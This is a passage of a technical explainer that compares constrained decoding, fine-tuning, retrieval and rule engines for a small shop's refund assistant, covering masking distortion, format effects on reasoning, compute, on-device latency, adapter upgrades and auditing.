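A model may also reach its length limit before it finishes. If the shop adds a free-text field for comments, the assistant can repeat itself there until the program cuts it off, which leaves an incomplete record. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a study of four formats, found that masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. The length limit is one possible reason the rest were invalid.

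### How masking distorts the model's preferences

Suppose the shop's schema accepts only "full exchange" or "store credit" for sale items. The model's most likely answer is "full refund", so it gives "full" a probability of 0.9 and "store" 0.1. After "full", it gives "exchange" only 0.01. After "store", it gives "credit" 0.9.

| Output | Free model | With masking | Model's preference among valid outputs |
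|---|---|---|---|
| full exchange | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.099 = 0.09 |
| store credit | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.099 = 0.91 |
| anything else | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

Both "full" and "store" can begin a valid output, so the mask allows both, and the model generates "full" 90% of the time. The mask then blocks "refund", leaving only "exchange". The customer therefore usually gets an offer of a full exchange, even though the model gave that offer a very low probability.

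Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, proposed correcting this by weighting each token:

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · c(x)

Here c(x) is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from x without constraints. "Full" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "store" gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so "store" now has a probability of 91%. Ordinary masking treats c as 1 for every permitted token.

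An experiment with Mixtral, an older open model, demonstrated the problem. When the prompt asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. The experiment then added a grammar that accepted only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because once the model starts with 0, it can write only zeros.

Calculating c exactly would mean considering every possible continuation. The researchers' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, but whenever the mask forbids tokens, it records how much probability they had and lowers its estimate of c for the choices that led there. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* that this can take thousands of outputs to start working. Their method instead takes an output generated under the mask, cuts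 it at a random point, writes a new ending under the mask, and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again is often impractical. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for test scripts for a database program, only 2 of 500 were valid.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, timed masking and the ASAp correction with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for logical formulas. Masking took 2.97 seconds per output, and ASAp took 16.62. After 100 outputs per grammar, ASAp was closer than masking to the model's own probabilities on only three of the 14 grammars. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output.

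Their own method, SHIM, leaves the language model frozen and trains a very small model to estimate c from the parser's state and the candidate token. It needs 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and up to five minutes of training. One version took 2.52 seconds per output and matched the model's preferences more closely than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars.

The shop doesn't need any of these methods for a field with three options. Its program can get the exact answer by calculating the model's probability for each complete option and rescaling the three results.

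### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. dottxt, a company that develops constrained decoding software, replied the same year that the comparison was unfair. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, but in its own experiments, structured reasoning could be harmless for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones.

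Lee and colleagues tested requests for JSON separately from masking, because a request changes the prompt and masking changes the decoding. They used questions on mathematics, science and logic, and four formats including JSON. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of the three smallest models without a required format, followed by the change in percentage points.

| Model | No format | Format requested | Format requested and enforced | Free answer, then reformatted |
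|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 | about +2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 | about +2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 | about +2 |

Most of the loss appeared when the researchers only requested the format. Masking added another 1.4 to 3.2 points of loss, nearly half the total for OLMo. Correcting the distortion described above could therefore recover only part of the loss.

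The loss may be partly due to the models writing less. The structured answers were shorter than the free ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most. The loss disappeared when the model answered freely and converted its answer in a second step. Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing when asked for a format, so the problem isn't inherent in structured output.

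Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct, valid answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the schema must permit the correct answer. If that answer has T tokens, masking changes its probability to

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Every Z is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller than P(answer). This doesn't contradict Park, Wang and their colleagues. In the sale example, masking raised the probability of "store credit" from 0.09 to 0.10, as the proof requires, but it also raised "full exchange" from 0.009 to 0.90. Both gains came from invalid outputs, which count as wrong answers in the proof. For the shop, an invalid record is a safer error than a valid record with the wrong decision, because its software can reject the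 invalid record and try again but would accept the valid one.

### The evidence on very small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found that enforcing a schema greatly increased the share of records that were valid but wrong. Three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters attempted 1,000 artificial problems, such as two-step sums. Ray either asked for JSON or enforced a schema that allowed only the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of records that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

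That last comparison exaggerates the practical loss, because the 19.7% includes correct answers in malformed records. If only usable records count, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. With the schema, the share of correct answers fell 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B but rose for SmolLM2-1.7B. For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, tested separately, it fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Much of this is probably because the models had no room to work out the answer. In a smaller test on four models, accuracy was 26.8% with the answer-only schema, 36.5% with an added field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the models reasoned before the constraint took effect.

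In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests for meetings into calendar records. It got 91.5% right when asked for JSON but 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Its errors were then almost always wrong durations, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. This drop is harder to explain because all the records were valid in both cases, so a mask should have had almost nothing to remove. The prompts or the layout of the records may have differed between the two cases. The published prompt template doesn't mention the field names that the schema requires, and the model could hardly have guessed them every time without further instructions.

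Masking improved the content in Chavan's tasks, which mostly involved copying information or choosing an action. Ray's main tasks required calculation, which the models had to do without writing anything down. This difference in tasks probably matters more than the small difference in model size.

### Constraining only the final answer

According to Lee and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, can solve only a limited class of problems. This gives a theoretical reason to separate reasoning from writing the restricted answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* lets the model reason in ordinary text first. When the model produces the token that would end its reply, the program switches on the mask and the model writes the answer in JSON. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens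 per reply, while using a second request to convert the answer nearly doubled the number of tokens.

A constraint on the final answer can also improve accuracy if it reflects something the developer knows about the answer, such as its length. Nguyen and colleagues gave models four names and asked for the last letter of each. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then extracted the answer from the models' reasoning. Requiring the extracted answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% when the reasoning came from Qwen3-1.7B, and from 86.8% to 89.9% when it came from Qwen3.5-9B.

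Constraints on the reasoning itself are less dependable. Making models start with "Let's think step by step" generally helped with mathematics but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6%.

The shop can apply this by reversing the two fields in its record, which currently make the assistant write its decision before the number of days. If "days" comes first, the 41 is already in the text when the model chooses between "refund" and "credit". A short field for the relevant policy could also help if it comes before the decision.

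### Constrained decoding or fine-tuning?

Researchers proposed constrained decoding as a substitute for fine-tuning as early as 2023, in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*. On validity, it has a clear advantage. Fine-tuning makes a forbidden token less likely but can't make it impossible. Suppose a fine-tuned model makes an error at one in every 1,000 structural tokens and a record contains 20 of them. The share of invalid records is then

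1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2.0%

According to *Lost in Space* (2025), the guarantee matters most for small models, which produce more invalid output and are more sensitive to the chosen format. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint well matched to the task helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

It is less clear whether masking or training gives more accurate content. *GrammarRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt models to a grammar while keeping the mask. The reward combined how likely the output was given the input with how well the input could be recovered from the output, so training needed no correct examples. Across three tasks and three model sizes, adding training to masking raised scores by an average of 9.8 points. But this doesn't show how well a fine-tuned model would do without the mask.

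Current benchmarks don't settle the question either. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures both whether a record fits its schema and whether its values are correct. It describes an older benchmark, JSONSchemaBench, that tests the coverage and speed of six masking programs on about 10,000 real schemas but doesn't test whether the content is correct. It also cites ExtractBench, in which leading models passed only 4.6% of the fields when extracting data from 35 PDF documents. These tests show why fitting the schema isn't enough, but they don't compare masking with fine-tuning on the same model.

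Masking now adds little time. *XGrammar* (2024) reports less than 40 microseconds per token for JSON. A model writing 50 tokens per second spends 20,000 microseconds on each, so the mask would add about 0.2%. Chavan measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 3.7% in four of the five models. Another program, Outlines, slowed four of them by 9% to 13%. For complex programming languages, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports calculating masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, though each grammar takes more preparation.

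A fine-tuned model can also save time because it may not need a description of the format in its prompt. Masking doesn't remove that need. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of a mask and a prompt that didn't mention the format, because the output was incoherent.

Changing the schema is much easier with masking than with fine-tuning, which would require new examples and another training run. If the shop adds "exchange" to its list of decisions, it edits the schema and the description in the prompt, and the program compiles a new machine. In Chavan's tests, compiling took XGrammar 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines averaged 2 to 5 seconds and took 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema.

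Training on one format may also fail to carry over to others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano answered mathematics questions about as accurately with an enforced JSON schema as with no enforced format. When XML was enforced, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

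## What does each approach cost to build, run and change?

Retrieval, constrained decoding and rules are cheap to change, but retrieved text slows every request. On a phone, a reply can take ten seconds or more to begin. Training avoids this delay, but the owner has to pay for it again when the policy or the base model changes. For a business as small as the shop, staff time will probably cost more than computation either way.

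### Setting up and making changes

| Approach | Work before launch | Extra work per request | Shortening the refund period to 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | Collect and check example replies, train, test | Little or none | Correct the examples, train and test again |
| Retrieval | Clean and split documents, build an index, test the search | A search, plus reading the passages | Edit the passage and update the index |
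| Constrained decoding | Write a schema | A check on each token | None, because the schema doesn't contain the period |
| Rule engine | Turn the policy into rules, connect the order database, write test cases | A few comparisons, sometimes another model call | Edit one number and rerun the tests |

The work of writing rules is easy to underestimate. A policy document can set a limit of "within 30 days of delivery" without covering orders that arrive in two parcels. A rule engine has to handle such cases, so the shop must settle them before launch.

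Rules can also save computation. If they make the decision and the model only puts it into words, the prompt has to include the decision but can leave out the policy.

### When retrieved text costs more than training

Reading or writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because calculating the gradients costs roughly twice as much as running the model. For a model with N = 3 billion parameters, t = 650 tokens of retrieved text add

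2Nt = 2 × 3×10⁹ × 650 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹² operations per request

Full fine-tuning on D = 15 million tokens costs about

6ND = 6 × 3×10⁹ × 15×10⁶ = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The retrieved text overtakes the training run after

6ND / 2Nt = 3D / t ≈ 69,000 requests

The model's size cancels out. At 200 messages a day, the shop would get there in about 11 months. This assumes that the trained model answers equally well without the text. Other assumptions move the figure a long way:

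| Assumption | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| One full run on 15 million tokens | 69,000 requests |
| The same run with LoRA | 46,000 requests |
| A LoRA run on 346,000 tokens | 1,100 requests |
| A full run every week | 69,000 requests per week |
| A 70B model writes the training text for one full run | 608,000 requests |
| The 650 tokens never change and the program caches them | 8 million requests |

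LoRA needs only about four operations per parameter, because the program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The third row is for the small Gemma run described earlier, with 24 passes through 72 answers, assuming 200 tokens per answer.

Producing training data can take far more compute or time than training on it. A 70B model uses 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations to write 15 million tokens, nearly eight times as many as the training run. Employees would need about 17 hours to write 500 replies at two minutes each, while the training run could take minutes on an H100 processor.

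Caching helps when every prompt opens with the same text, such as a one-page policy. The program saves the keys and values that the attention layers calculated for that text, so the model doesn't have to process it again. New tokens still have to attend to the saved text. For a 650-token policy and a model with 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each token's activations, this takes about 4 × 3,072 × 28 × 650 = 2.2 × 10⁸ operations per new token. A question and reply totaling 150 tokens would therefore add less than 1% of the operations needed to process the policy. Caching is less useful for retrieved passages, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. The program can reuse a passage's keys and values only if the prompt is identical up to that point.

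Wu (2025) argues in *On representation steering* that steering vectors save little computation compared with an instruction in the prompt. The estimate covers only the computation used to generate new tokens, so it applies to a cached instruction but not to a passage the model has to read for the first time.

The break-even calculation also counts all operations equally. Training can run overnight on a rented machine, but a customer has to wait while the model processes retrieved text.

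### How long a phone takes to read

*MobileRAG* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2025) measured three small models on a Samsung Galaxy S24. The delays in the third column follow from the models' reading speeds.

| Model | Prompt tokens read per second | Delay for 650 tokens | Battery use per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90 | 7 seconds | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 13 seconds | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 35 | 19 seconds | 0.36% |

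Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote ten tokens per second, so a 100-token reply would take another ten seconds.

The researchers reduced the delay by trimming the retrieved documents. A small encoder scores overlapping groups of three sentences, and the program keeps the highest-scoring group from each document plus one sentence on either side. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this cut the average document from 287 tokens to 198. Qwen2.5 1.5B began its answer after 16.9 seconds instead of 23.3, and energy use per question fell from 175 to 128 joules, while accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA, where answers depend on several facts, the documents shrank by only 7%.

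Answers can still be slow on a newer phone. In *SmartRAG*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-1.7B on a OnePlus 15 with a system that links facts across documents. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 36.9 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds when the model only had to plan the search. Their conservative settings left some of the hardware unused, so a faster system is possible. A 4B model was even slower, and they judged it impractical for interactive use.

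An H100 could do the 3.9 × 10¹² operations from the earlier calculation in about two milliseconds at peak speed, so the reading delay is mainly a problem for phones and other small devices.

Constrained decoding and rules add much less time. The reported masking time for XGrammar is 40 microseconds per token. Even if a phone took ten times as long, masking would add only 0.4% to the writing time of a model that produces ten tokens per second. A rule that checks whether 41 is more than 30 takes practically no time. However, if the model must first turn the customer's message into a record for the rule engine, writing a 20-token record adds two seconds at that speed.

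### Memory and storage

A long prompt also takes up memory, because the model keeps the keys and values for every token. The number of bytes is

M = x · (dₖ + dᵥ) · L · b

where x is the number of tokens, dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of the keys and values stored per layer, L is the number of layers and b is the number of bytes per number. For a 28-layer model with dₖ = dᵥ = 1,024 and two bytes per number, 650 tokens take 75 MB. A prompt of 128,000 tokens would take 14.7 GB, almost ten times as much as the weights of a 3B model at 4 bits.

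In tests by Jiang and colleagues, answering questions took about 4.1 GB of memory with the 1.7B model and 6.5 to 6.8 GB with the 4B model. According to Park, Lee and Kim, the Galaxy S24 leaves only 5 to 6 GB for apps, so the 4B version wouldn't fit.

Compressing a model's weights frees memory, but some models then use retrieved text less well. In *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024) had models predict a person's product ratings from their earlier reviews. At 4 bits, the 7B model OpenChat needed 4.2 GB and did as well with five retrieved reviews as it did at 16 bits. Llama-3-8B did 13% worse at 4 bits than at 16 with five reviews, and 23% worse when reviews filled a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.

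The size of the datastore matters only for large collections. *EdgeRAG* (Seemakhupt, Liu and Khan, 2024) describes an index of 5.23 million records that takes 18.5 GB, more than twice the memory of the 8 GB test device. When an index didn't fit in memory, the slowest 5% of searches took over 64 times as long as the median. Keeping only a summary of each group of passages in memory, and computing the other embeddings when needed, made those slow searches more than four times as fast. The shop doesn't need this, because 500 passages take only 1.5 MB with embeddings of 768 numbers at four bytes each.

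A device can also process some of the text in advance, for example while it is charging. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn each passage into a few vectors used for both search and answering. The models matched ordinary retrieval with about a tenth of the context. With Gemma 3 1B, each passage becomes 16 vectors of 1,152 numbers, or 37 KB at 16 bits, while 100 words of plain text take less than 1 KB. The method therefore uses more storage to save processing time when answering, and the owner has to train the model.

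### Switching between adapters

An owner can keep several LoRA adapters for one base model, perhaps one for customer replies and another for product descriptions. In *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B takes up about 35 MB, compared with 3.4 GB for the model at the same precision.

Switching is harder on a phone's neural processor, which runs a fixed program compiled in advance. In *Unlocking the Edge deployment and ondevice acceleration...*, Kodavanti, Vajrala and colleagues (2026) tested three solutions with a 1B model on a Galaxy S24. They work for Samsung, so the figures are the manufacturer's own.

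| Design | Size | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 718 MB | 45 ms | 22 ms |
| A program for each of two tasks, with shared base weights | 1.1 GB | 45 ms | 22 ms |
| One program containing all adapters | 894 MB | 75 ms | 30 ms |
| One program that receives the adapter as input | 686 MB | 52 ms | 25 ms |

The last design suits an owner with many adapters, because the program doesn't grow with each one. Switching adapters on a graphics card takes almost no time; *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports less than a millisecond for Qwen3.5-9B. But on medical questions, its medical adapter scored 75.0% and its finance adapter 75.4%, so an owner should check that separate adapters are worth having.

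Memory becomes a problem when every customer has an adapter. Two thousand adapters of 35 MB would take 70 GB, and the widely used llama.cpp loads all of them when it starts. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes a system that served up to 2,000 adapters on small computers with 8 to 64 GB of memory. Switching adapters also makes cached prompts less useful, because the saved keys and values are valid only for the adapter that was active when the model read the text.

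### When the base model changes

A LoRA adapter stores changes to particular weight matrices, and a new model may not have those matrices. Chen and colleagues give the example of a Qwen3 adapter, which can't run on Qwen3.5 because the newer model has fewer layers and replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with a different type.

An adapter may still load on an updated model but not work well. The researchers trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. Moving the adapters to an updated Qwen3-4B with the same architecture lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also found that an old adapter did worse on updated versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and that retraining every adapter works but delays the new model's release.

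The table shows percent accuracy on the film tags before and after three larger upgrades. The general adapter was trained on other people's tags.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model, general adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model, general adapter and eight retrieved examples | 39.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
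| New model, retrained personal adapter | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| New model, Heirloom | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |

Retraining restored the lost accuracy but needed each person's old tags, whereas Heirloom needs only the film descriptions. It trains a new adapter to reproduce the probability that the old personal model gives each tag. For the 4B upgrade, this took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15 and used 20% of the battery.

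Retrieved examples carried over to the new model without training, but they worked much less well there than a retrained adapter. A datastore that is easy to move is of little use if retrieval is the wrong method for the task. This task required the model to infer people's tastes rather than look up a fact such as a refund period.

A supplier may also stop supporting the adapters an owner depends on. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) presented adapter training as a feature for app developers. Each adapter worked with only one version of the built-in model, which changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. A developer who asked on Apple's forum for the next version of the training tools was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27 (thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*). The owner of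 an open model can avoid forced upgrades by keeping the old weights.

The shop can keep its documents, rules and schema when it changes models. It may have to recompile the schema, because the new model may divide text into different tokens. It also has to repeat its tests of reading and refusals. Average accuracy isn't enough for these tests, because in the 4B upgrade, Heirloom slightly raised average accuracy but turned 15% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones.

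### Keeping documents and rules current

An outdated document doesn't trigger an error message. If the shop adds its 14-day policy but leaves the 30-day version in the datastore, the search may return either or both. Each document therefore needs a start date, an end date and a named person who removes it when it expires. The search program can then exclude expired documents before ranking the rest.

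Rules can conflict too. Suppose one rule gives store credit after 30 days, and another gives a refund for faulty goods at any time. Both apply to a faulty kettle returned on day 41, so the shop has to decide which takes priority. With 40 rules, there are 780 pairs that might conflict. A program can search for many of these conflicts by running made-up orders through the rules, which is harder to do with ordinary prose. But it can't check whether a rule still matches what the shop wants, so rules need an owner as well.

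Training examples need the same care. If the shop deletes them after the first run, it can't correct an old decision or easily train a new model.

### What an auditor can check

Suppose a customer complains that a shop refused to refund her kettle. With retrieval, the shop can look up the passage that was in the prompt and confirm what text the model received. An auditor can then rerun the request with an altered passage to see whether the model used it. Park, Lee and Kim show users the documents behind each answer, and the system by Jiang and colleagues links every extracted fact to its source paragraph.

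A rule engine can record how it reached the decision:

- Delivery on 3 March and request on 13 April, so 41 days have passed.
- Rule 7, version 3: after 30 days, give store credit.
- Decision: store credit.

An auditor can check each line of the record without running a language model. The record may still be wrong if a model extracted the wrong date from the customer's message, so the shop should also save the source of each fact. A schema shows only that "credit" was a permitted decision, not why it was made.

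A fine-tuned model leaves a training set, but nobody can point to the example that caused a particular reply. The auditor has to infer the model's behaviour by testing it, for instance with requests from day 1 to day 60 in many different wordings. Even 300 tests without an error leave room for doubt. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At 200 messages a day, that error rate would mean two wrong replies. The tests are also informative only if their messages resemble real ones.

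Whichever method the shop uses, it should save the version of the model, documents and rules with each decision. Otherwise an auditor who investigates a complaint in June about a decision made in April may check it against a policy that didn't exist yet.
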